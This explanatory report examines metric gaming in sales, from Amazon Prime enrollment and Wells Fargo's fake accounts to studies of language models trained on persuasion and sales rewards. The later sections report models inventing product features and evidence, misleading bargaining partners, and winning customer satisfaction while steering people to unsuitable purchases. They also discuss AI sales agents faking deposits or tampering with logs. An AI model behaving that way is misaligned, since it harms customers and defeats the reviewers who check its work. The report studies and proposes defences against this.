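Most of these claims remain allegations, but shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). A jury was to decide much of the rest, but the two sides settled in September 2025, within days of the trial's opening.

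Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. It must disclose Prime's terms clearly, get customers' express consent before charging them, give them an obvious button for declining Prime, and let them cancel easily. It can no longer label the decline button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Two executives must comply with the order for three years but pay nothing.

Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A spokesman said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" and that it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

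Some of the most damaging evidence against Amazon came from its own files. The FTC's settlement announcement quoted employees who had described leading people to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Investigators found this in what staff had written to one another, and Prime membership figures would not have shown it.

### Comparing the penalty with the fees

A settlement of this size may not make it unprofitable for a company to choose screens like these by sign-ups alone. Spread over 35 million people, $2.5 billion comes to about $71 each. That is roughly six months of membership at the annual price of $139 given in Business Recorder's *Amazon reaches $2.5bn settlement over Prime enrollment practices* (2025). A person who joined by accident and took a year to notice would have paid nearly twice that amount.

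Fees overstate profit because Amazon has to deliver parcels and pay for films, though members who don't know they have joined probably cost little to serve. Some of the 35 million may also have wanted Prime, and the price was lower in earlier years. The public figures can't show whether Amazon gained or lost overall, but on those figures the settlement was not obviously large enough to wipe out the gain.

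A company deciding in advance would also have to allow for the chance that nobody sues. In the simplest terms, a misleading design pays when

profit per affected customer > chance of a penalty × penalty per affected customer

A $71 penalty with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed has an expected cost of about $7, or less than three weeks of Prime fees. Lina Khan, who headed the FTC when it filed the case, called the settlement "a drop in the bucket for Amazon", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, called it a monumental win. Both could be right, because a sum that Amazon can easily absorb might still deter smaller companies.

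An experiment of any length would also miss the cost of a fine, because a fine falls on the whole company, not on the customers who saw a particular screen. If a company had kept a holdout group on clear screens for six years, that group would have had fewer members and lower revenue throughout, and the fine would not have appeared in either group's results. Someone would have to decide how much of the fine to attribute to the misleading design, and by then the team that ran the original test may have collected its bonuses and moved on.

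### Rules in late 2026

In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) requires online sellers to disclose the main terms, obtain informed consent and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, largely because the agency had skipped a procedural step, as Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) explains. The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments.

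More than 30 states have their own automatic-renewal laws, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). Bode's *click to cancel* (2026) reports that New York City passed click-to-cancel rules in July 2026. Since May 2025, a separate FTC rule on hidden fees has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. The rule took effect almost ten years after StubHub's switch.

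In the European Union, the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, and consumer law bans pre-ticked boxes for extra charges. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled way to withdraw from a contract online wherever customers have the right to do so. That right usually lasts 14 days, so it does little to help someone who discovers a forgotten subscription six months later. The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns more broadly.

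### Distrust, complaints and customers who leave

Companies sometimes assume that customers will respond to a bad design by trusting the company less and then leaving. Evidence of lost trust is easier to find than evidence of customers leaving. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) describes a survey of 98 people who looked at manipulative consent screens for cars. Of these, 81.6% said they would read such screens more carefully in future, and 71.2% of that group (about 57 people, or 58% of the full sample) said they now trusted car manufacturers less.

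It is less clear what people would do about it. A smaller group felt that they had no real choice anyway, and the researchers conclude that recognising manipulation doesn't by itself lead people to protect themselves. Respondents also stated only their intentions, just after the survey had drawn attention to the problem, and nobody checked whether they later read a consent screen or bought a different car. StubHub's records cover what buyers did but not what they thought of the company. No study described here follows the same customers from encountering a misleading design to distrusting the company and then leaving it.

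Complaints are another possible warning. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) cites FTC figures showing that complaints about subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 in 2025, though some of the rise may reflect more subscriptions or more publicity. Complaints are still few relative to the alleged harm, since people who don't know they are paying have no reason to complain yet. The FTC received more than 100,000 subscription complaints about all companies over five years. If every one had concerned Prime, that would be only about one for every 350 people whom Amazon allegedly enrolled without their knowledge.

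Legal action is rarer still. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the FTC brought five lawsuits over negative option plans and reached six separate settlements. States and private lawyers also bring cases, but these cases can take a long time. According to Deceptive Design, a website that catalogues manipulative interfaces, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub over hidden fees and other tactics in August 2024, nine years after the company adopted them across its whole site.

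A company can't count on later results to reveal a misleading design. An analyst who extended StubHub's measurement window from ten days to twelve months would have become more confident in hiding the fee, because the measurements left out buyers' losses. Anyone who compared the listing price with the checkout price could have found the problem in a few minutes.

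## Wells Fargo: sales targets and a quality check that was gamed

Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened accounts for customers without their consent, whereas Amazon's and StubHub's customers had at least clicked on something. The bank also tracked a second metric meant to catch bad sales, but employees learned to raise that one too.

Most of the evidence comes from later investigations. Lawyers hired by the bank's independent directors interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The directors were partly judging their own board, so their account of what managers hid from them should be read with some caution. But the bank admitted many of the same facts in its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, in which prosecutors agreed not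 to charge the bank if it kept to the terms.

### Products per household

The bank's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank. From at least 2000, Wells Fargo published the division's "cross-sell" ratio:

cross-sell = accounts and products held ÷ households banking with the branches

The ratio reached 6.16 at the end of 2013. Executives told investors that its growth proved the bank was meeting more of its customers' needs. The pay of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division from 2007, depended partly on that growth.

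To keep the ratio rising, Tolstedt's team raised sales targets nearly every year until 2013. Staff called them "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each target built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody wanted. For example, a branch might make 1,000 sales one year, 100 of them worthless, and get a target of 1,050 for the next. If it again makes 900 genuine sales, it needs 150 worthless ones to meet the target.

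In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 earned $800. But employees who admitted misconduct usually blamed pressure, not the bonus. Daily reports ranked districts, and some managers phoned branches several times a day. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

Some employees opened accounts and ordered cards in existing customers' names, then set the PINs themselves. Others persuaded people to accept accounts they didn't need. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

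Wells Fargo estimated that between May 2011 and July 2015 its employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised, according to the *Consent Order* (2016) issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), issued by the OCC, the bank's main federal regulator, cites a later count of about 3.5 million accounts. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016.

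### The funding check

After an increase in misconduct cases in 2002, the Community Bank began to track whether customers put money into their new accounts. The idea was sensible, since a person who wants an account normally uses it, while an account opened in secret should stay empty. The bank called its measure the Rolling Funding Rate:

funding rate = new accounts with more than a trivial deposit ÷ all new accounts

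The measure covered checking and savings accounts. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if their rate fell below 85%. In Arizona, the regional head told a district manager to keep branches above 87.5% and warned of the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100%.

According to Wells Fargo's directors, senior leaders tolerated some poor-quality accounts because they feared that strict quality rules would make bankers too cautious and lose the bank good sales. Witnesses said Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the targets, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The directors give no statistical basis for either threshold. A threshold of 87.5% allows one empty account for every seven funded ones.

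Bankers also had to get individual accounts funded. According to investigators' notes on one employee, a new account needed $100 before the banker received credit for the sale. By the end of 2013, the funding rate was also part of ordinary bankers' bonus plans.

Employees responded with what the bank called simulated funding. They moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one without asking, or briefly deposited their own. For example, a branch where customers had funded 80 of 100 new accounts would fail the 85% test. If an employee moved $100 into eight of the empty accounts, the rate would rise to 88%, which passes both thresholds, and the bankers would get credit for eight more sales, even though none of those eight customers had decided to use the account. As with the prize draw that raised logins in the Netflix section, the metric would no longer indicate willing customers.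 Paying bonuses only after months of real use would have made simulated funding harder.

### What the funding rate revealed

The funding rate was still informative. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to about 77% in September 2012 as the targets became harder to meet, even though simulated funding hid some of the decline. Leaders called unused and unwanted products "slippage" and considered some of it normal in any retail business. The people who saw the falling rate decided that its level was tolerable.

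The funding rate was a much worse guide to where the problem was. After 2009, the Los Angeles region had a better funding rate than the division as a whole, yet the Los Angeles and Orange County region had the most suspected simulated funding per employee. A manager who ranked regions by funding rate would have started looking somewhere else. Los Angeles still had the better rate after consultants removed the suspect accounts, so faked deposits don't fully explain the difference.

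The rate then rose above 95% by 2016. Wells Fargo's directors treat this as a sign of improvement, and suspected simulated funding declined from late 2013. But the OCC concluded that the record does not show a fall in misconduct between 2013 and 2016. A rate of 95% could mean that employees had stopped opening fake accounts or that they were funding nearly all of them.

Employees also interfered with the bank's customer surveys. They replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses so that nobody could reach those who might give a poor score or mention an account they didn't know about. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 phone numbers. When the bank investigated such changes in 2013 and 2014, it looked only for employees who had made at least 50 in three months.

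In May 2015 the chief executive, John Stumpf, wrote to a colleague that about 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system, and that about two-thirds of those had been "gaming the monitoring of the system". He meant this as reassurance that the bank wasn't forcing products on customers, but the gamed surveys were one of the few ways the bank could find out whether it was.

### The other measures

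| Measure | What it showed | How leaders interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Products per household | Rose until late 2013, then levelled off and fell in 2014 | Proof that the strategy worked |
| Funding rate | About 90% in 2005, below 80% in 2012, above 95% by 2016 | Normal slippage, then improvement |
| Customer and staff surveys | Positive | Evidence of good management |
| Misconduct allegations per quarter | 288 in mid-2007, 1,469 in late 2013, 958 in early 2016 | A few bad employees |
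| Internal audits of sales monitoring | "Effective" in 2011 and 2013 | The controls caught offenders |

The cross-sell ratio was a poor guide even to real sales. It grew by 0.11 in 2013, which the bank announced as a record. According to the Department of Justice agreement, 0.04 of this came from a type of account the bank had newly added to the calculation, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year.

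It is less clear how much fake accounts inflated the ratio. When the directors' consultants removed all the unfunded and suspect accounts they had data on, the ratio never fell by more than 0.04, which was less than 1%. Yet managers in the division recognised that up to 10% of the products in the ratio had gone unused during the previous year. Both figures can be right, because the bank closed most empty deposit accounts within 90 days, so few were in the ratio at any one time, while unused debit cards could stay in it for up to four years.

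The auditors mistakenly rated the process effective because the bank identified, investigated and dismissed offenders. They didn't interview bankers to find out why there were so many.

### Who exposed it

Bank staff understood the problem early. Cases of sales gaming rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. In a 2004 report, an internal investigator wrote that employees felt they couldn't meet their targets without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or removing the targets. The chief auditor received the report, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed its recommendations further up.

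Complaints went directly to senior executives. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed against five former executives in 2020, quotes a 2012 letter in which an employee told Tolstedt that managers had raised goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. The OCC also alleged that at least 5,000 customers complained about a lack of consent between December 2013 and September 2015.

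Stumpf and Tolstedt learned in late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales misconduct. They were pleased because they took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure included only people the bank had caught, and it dismissed a different 1% every year.

The bank's monitoring eventually detected simulated funding. In September 2013, reports of unusual deposits and changed phone numbers in Los Angeles led to an investigation and dismissals. The *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the bank's sales practices in October and December. Managers first described the practices to the board as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, but the bank kept its sales targets.

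That winter, the bank temporarily paused its proactive monitoring because it was worried about the number of dismissals. The pause makes the later fall in allegations harder to interpret.

The bank recognised that simulated funding could cost customers money in fees only after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued on 4 May 2015. Two weeks later, managers reported 230 dismissals to the board's risk committee, although the bank's investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations for sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014. Directors learned the total of about 5,300 from the settlements of 8 September 2016. The bank abolished its product sales targets on 1 October.

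The practice had therefore shown up in internal investigations, complaints and monitoring before any outsider found it. The bank gave up the target only under pressure from journalists, a city lawsuit and federal regulators.

### Small fees and large penalties

According to the CFPB, the suspect deposit accounts generated about $2 million in fees, and the credit cards generated $403,145. The fees averaged a little over a dollar per account, and fewer than one account in twenty incurred any.

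In 2016 the bank paid penalties of $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases, including $500 million for investors, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These payments total $3.185 billion, roughly 1,300 times the fees, and do not include settlements with states and private plaintiffs. The bank's market value also fell by about $7.8 billion over three drops in its share price after the 2016 settlements.

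Individuals paid much less. The OCC fined the last three executives in its cases a total of $18.5 million, according to American Banker's *OCC fines three former Wells Fargo executives a combined $18.5 million*. Eight others had already paid about $43 million, the OCC reports.

Fees were never the main benefit of the scheme, so the comparison with fees understates the bank's reasons for continuing it. The OCC alleged that the sales model was highly profitable because the pressure also produced more legitimate sales, and that the inflated cross-sell ratio supported the share price. The profit-and-loss statement for any year from 2002 to 2015 would probably have supported keeping the targets.

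The direct costs were also too small to attract attention. Empty accounts closed automatically, usually without a charge. Lawsuits from employees dismissed for sales misconduct settled for less than $1 million in total over a year and a half. The board's audit committee looked for problems large enough to affect the financial statements, and this one was too small. Until 2015, staff who considered harm to customers usually counted only fees and penalties, not the misuse of a customer's identity. The large losses came only after outsiders made the scale of the practice public, so measuring over a longer period would not have revealed them in advance.

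### Human and AI sales agents

A company that used AI agents to sell accounts could easily recreate much of this, since it would still have a sales target. The agent might know from its instructions, or from seeing which sales succeeded, that an account needs $100 to earn credit. Most customers would still not notice losing a dollar.

Wells Fargo's employees cheated largely because they were afraid of losing their jobs, so the bank could reduce cheating by removing that pressure. But an AI agent may cheat without any such pressure, simply because its training rewarded sales, so a company can't assume its agents are selling honestly just because it has no harsh managers.

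AI agents may also be less likely than employees to expose each other. Some of the bank's employees refused to cheat, called the ethics line or wrote to the chief executive. Copies of a single model have the same training, so if one copy will fake a deposit, the others probably will too. Cheating could also spread faster among AI agents. Bad habits spread at the bank as managers moved between branches, but a software update could introduce a new way of cheating at every branch on the same day.

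The main advantage of AI agents is that software can log every message and transfer, so a reviewer can check whether the customer said yes. Wells Fargo had no complete record of what bankers said to customers, which is one reason it could only estimate how many accounts were unauthorised. The agent must not be able to edit its logs or the contact details that the company uses for surveys, which Wells Fargo's bankers could change.

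The reviewer also needs to be independent of the sales target. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt. The OCC fined her $10 million, partly for giving its examiners false or incomplete information, and found she had not disclosed the thresholds the bank used to look for misconduct.

Someone also has to read the logs. Millions of Wells Fargo accounts had received a transfer of exactly the minimum opening amount and then shown no further activity. The bank had those records all along, but it did not hire consultants to search them across all its branches until after the city sued.

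## Language models trained to win the sale

A company that replaces its sales staff with a language model can train the model by reinforcing whatever wording wins customers. Several research teams have done this with simulated shoppers, jurors and hagglers, and checked whether the models became less honest even though nobody had rewarded them for lying. Such training changes the model itself, whereas telling a ready-made agent to maximize profit, as in the simulated shops, changes only its instructions.

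### Training on what customers choose

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in versions with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). The models wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, with 1,024 product descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities. (One of the sample characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

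The simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, works like this:

1. The model writes two pitches for the same product, each after some private reasoning.
2. The 20 customers read both pitches, comment on them and choose one.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other.
4. They adjust the model's parameters to make the winning text more likely.

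The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer wrote about the two pitches. These comments might show which part of a pitch worked, which the customer's choice alone doesn't.

Before and after training, the models had instructions to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The trained models did not always comply. In a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case, the untrained model did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention.

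### How much sales and deception rose

To measure deception, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, judge the test pitches three times and averaged the results. They measured sales by having customers choose between a trained model's pitch and the untrained model's pitch for the same product, so a 50% win rate is a tie.

| Model and training | Share of choices won | Pitches judged deceptive | Relative rise in deception |
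|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% | |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% | |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and deception rose by 14.0%. The abstract's figures for elections, another of the paper's tasks, combine results from different models. El and Zou kept both pairings in the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. The sales figure measures only which pitch customers chose, because every customer had to buy.

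The relative rises sound large because deception was rare to begin with. In counts, the judge flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's 1,024 pitches in its three runs, and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback. Most of the 14% rise comes from the untrained model's count of 18. If that count had also been 26, the rise would have been under 3%. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning is more consistent, from 7 to 11 flagged pitches per run before training to 13 to 17 after, but the average difference is about five pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

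El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deception rose again for both models and both methods. The largest increase was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. Across the two experiments, the rate rose in all eight comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since each untrained model is the baseline for two trained ones, but together they make a small real effect more likely than not.

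Deception can't explain most of the extra sales, however. With text feedback, the share of deceptive Llama pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional deceptive pitch had won all of its customers instead of half, Llama's share of choices would have risen by only 0.16 points, but it rose by 5.9. If the judge is right, a company could discard every pitch it flags and keep nearly all of the gain. Qwen's deception rate rose while its sales hardly changed, so a manager looking only at sales would have had no reason to read the pitches.

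The judge's labels may be wrong, though. It checked whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. An advertisement that invents a silicone case is deceptive but doesn't recommend deception, so the judge may have missed some false claims. Human labels agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 pitches, but that sample is too small to measure an error rate of one or two in a hundred, which would be enough to obscure these results.

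### What happened with human readers

Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. Participants favoured the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

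The participants read two pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy. They didn't have the original description, so they couldn't notice an invented material, and nobody received a product. El and Zou did not measure returns, repeat purchases or regret, so it is unknown whether buyers would later return the watch case or even notice that it wasn't silicone. Their experiment does show how delayed harm could arise, since training on choices may add false claims and readers choose the resulting text.

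They also trained GPT-4o mini, which then won up to 58% of choices in the sales task, but they published deception rates only for Llama and Qwen. OpenAI's system let them train the model on the sales task but rejected training on election speeches as unsafe.

### Stronger pressure and more invention

A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, which makes an invented fact easier to identify than in an ordinary sales conversation. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a larger model playing a juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was simply

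reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model shifted the belief of a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, by an average of 0.37. After training, the average shift was 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Although the model was trained only on trials, it also made more than twice as many false claims as it had before training when the researchers had it persuade a buyer to view a house.

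Honest methods could also have earned reward. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 conversations and found that logical argument, misrepresentation and invented facts were all associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not depend on whether the method was honest. El and Zou trained in a single pass, keeping the better of two pitches, while Wei and colleagues ran 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly tries new messages and learns from their scores. The heavier optimization may partly explain why their results differ, but the two studies also used different tasks and counted falsehoods differently.

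Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. The longer the models had been trained, the worse they were at recognising a given invention, and they did worse still when asked mid-trial. A reviewer who reads a model's reasoning to catch deception may therefore find only a confident mistake, with no sign of an intention to lie, and would need to compare the claim with the evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) approaches the same question by estimating a shopping assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, then comparing them with its claims. It reports that training on human feedback can make assistants more prone to statements made with no regard for the truth.

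The best remedy in the trial experiment combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A judge has to read the messages during training to apply the penalty, because the juror's belief alone does not show which claims were false.

### Bargaining for profit

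*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) rewarded a model for money instead of persuasion. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to sell cheap goods, such as rice, to a buyer who haggled over the price. If the seller could get $1 elsewhere and the buyer would have to pay $2, any price in between would benefit both. The researchers told the model both limits and rewarded it for the share of the gap between them that it captured.

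Prices rose by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training algorithm. An AI judge scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), and the trained seller's score fell by up to 0.72. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer, an untrained copy of the model, would have done better to shop elsewhere. The reward measured only the seller's profit, which looked excellent.

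When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, its messages sometimes stayed almost identical to the untrained model's bland pleasantries while its price offers went past the other side's limit. A reviewer who read only the messages could miss the problem. To catch it, they would also need the offers and some idea of what the goods were worth.

Larger models were also misleading, even without bargaining training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five such models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only one side knew both sides' limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The better-informed side usually got the worse deal, so its misleading statements didn't help.

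Unlike some other studies, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear rise in how often models deceived when training rewards favoured the business. The estimated rate rose by up to 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance. The rate was already about 51% before training, and one form of training for honesty lowered it to 40%. However, one kind of fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of lies from 41% to about 76%, a change that a company would miss if it only counted lies. This happened whether the training was meant to favour the business or honesty.

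Quality can also fall without any agent pursuing a score. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which 20 agents answered arithmetic questions, and altered copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. When the market paid for any answer and charged for the length of the output, accuracy dropped from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. The agents never learned how the market paid them. The experiment involved no retraining or selling, but a company that copies its best-selling prompts from one branch to the next applies similar selection. A reviewer who checked the sums would see the problem immediately, but should find no plan to cut corners in the agents' reasoning.

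### A trained sales agent on real websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest test on real customers, a company's study of its own sales agent, Javo. Tannenbaum's company built Javo by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training favoured replies that were followed by a sign of progress, such as a stated intention to buy, over replies after which the customer stalled or left. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, no agent, or an agent running on GPT-5.2. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to human staff.

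Among visitors who used the chat, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. The usual warning signs did not get worse:

| | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% (no agent) |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% (no agent) |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) |
| Audited replies with unsupported claims | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2) |

These later outcomes, which El and Zou lacked, suggest that a company can train an agent to sell without increasing returns. But Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product features, and a filter on the websites checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. Tannenbaum also tested a version trained without those examples. It scored slightly higher than the full version on a sales benchmark (7.13 against 7.01 out of 10),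 but it succeeded on 58% of customer-service tasks governed by store policy, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the original model.

The field results warrant caution. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he acknowledges that the study had no independent statistical review or registration. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. If both figures are right, adding the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue per visitor by about 6%, which is hard to explain when only 8% of visitors used the chat. The study deducted refunds and cancellations from revenue only until 30 days after the trial, and a return rate can reflect only the problems that buyers discover.

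### Letting the customer see the outcome first

Returns and complaints normally arrive after training ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to include such consequences in training. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People usually give this feedback right after the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that such judgments can mislead when the consequences come later or depend on information nobody has yet.

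Liang and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main setting, a shopping assistant can see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. Training proceeds as follows:

1. A simulated customer who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, has conversations with two versions of the assistant.
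2. After each conversation the customer buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer, now aware of both outcomes, chooses the better service.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce the preferred kind of conversation.

For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants in the same way but left out the third step, so the customer judged each service before learning the outcome.

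They scored the customer's true benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is

true benefit = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

In one example, two of three televisions had 8K resolution. Buying the one at $1,438 would score 1, and buying the one at $1,860 would score 0.77. The third cost $1,010, and its listing did not specify the resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the third television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

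### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true benefit fell. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 and true benefit reached −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave an average rating of 0.41 and a true benefit of 0.18.

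Those figures come from a training method in which the model keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores. When the researchers instead trained the model on a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback did less damage, and the true benefit was −0.51. This fits the general pattern that a program does more harm the harder it optimizes a flawed measure. The researchers found the same conflict between satisfaction and benefit when assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

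They then tested two versions of the newer Llama 3 on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a menu and read replies the assistant had generated in advance. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
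|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A manager who looked only at the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. That rating correlated clearly with true benefit for the assistant trained with hindsight, but had no significant correlation with it for the assistant trained on immediate feedback. Training a model to maximize early satisfaction therefore made early satisfaction a poor measure of that model's benefit to users.

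The purchases were imaginary and the session took about five minutes, so the study can't show how long people would stay angry or whether they would avoid the shop afterwards. But unlike El and Zou's experiment, it compares the same people's opinions before and after they learned the truth.

### Why hindsight helps

Feedback given straight after a conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can change that expectation. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1, and that a set with no stated resolution has a 20% chance of being suitable. An honest assistant says that the resolution is unknown, and the customer leaves with nothing, for a value of 0. A dishonest one says that the set has 8K. If the customer is now 95% sure that it is suitable, the purchase seems to be worth

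0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

Its real expected value is

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60

Hindsight feedback penalizes the assistant for lying about the television's resolution, even though immediate feedback rewards it. The assistant's claim can still influence what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the television's resolution in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback still protects against such lies when the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

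They also work out how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. Suppose each later period counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit per period varies within a range R. If the evaluator sees only the first N periods after the starting point, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ)

With monthly periods, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, at most 10 is at stake. The error can be as large as 8.1 after one month, 2.5 after twelve and 0.2 after 36. So hindsight also has a measurement window, and lengthening it helps only with outcomes that the customer sees and the simulation predicts correctly.

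### When hindsight fails

The simulation can be wrong. When Liang and colleagues replaced their 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small assistant's own model, true benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging, but the simulator mostly had to reveal whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting whether a television will break in its third year. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap sets will last ten years, the assistant can learn to recommend them without distorting anything, because every simulated customer will be pleased with them.

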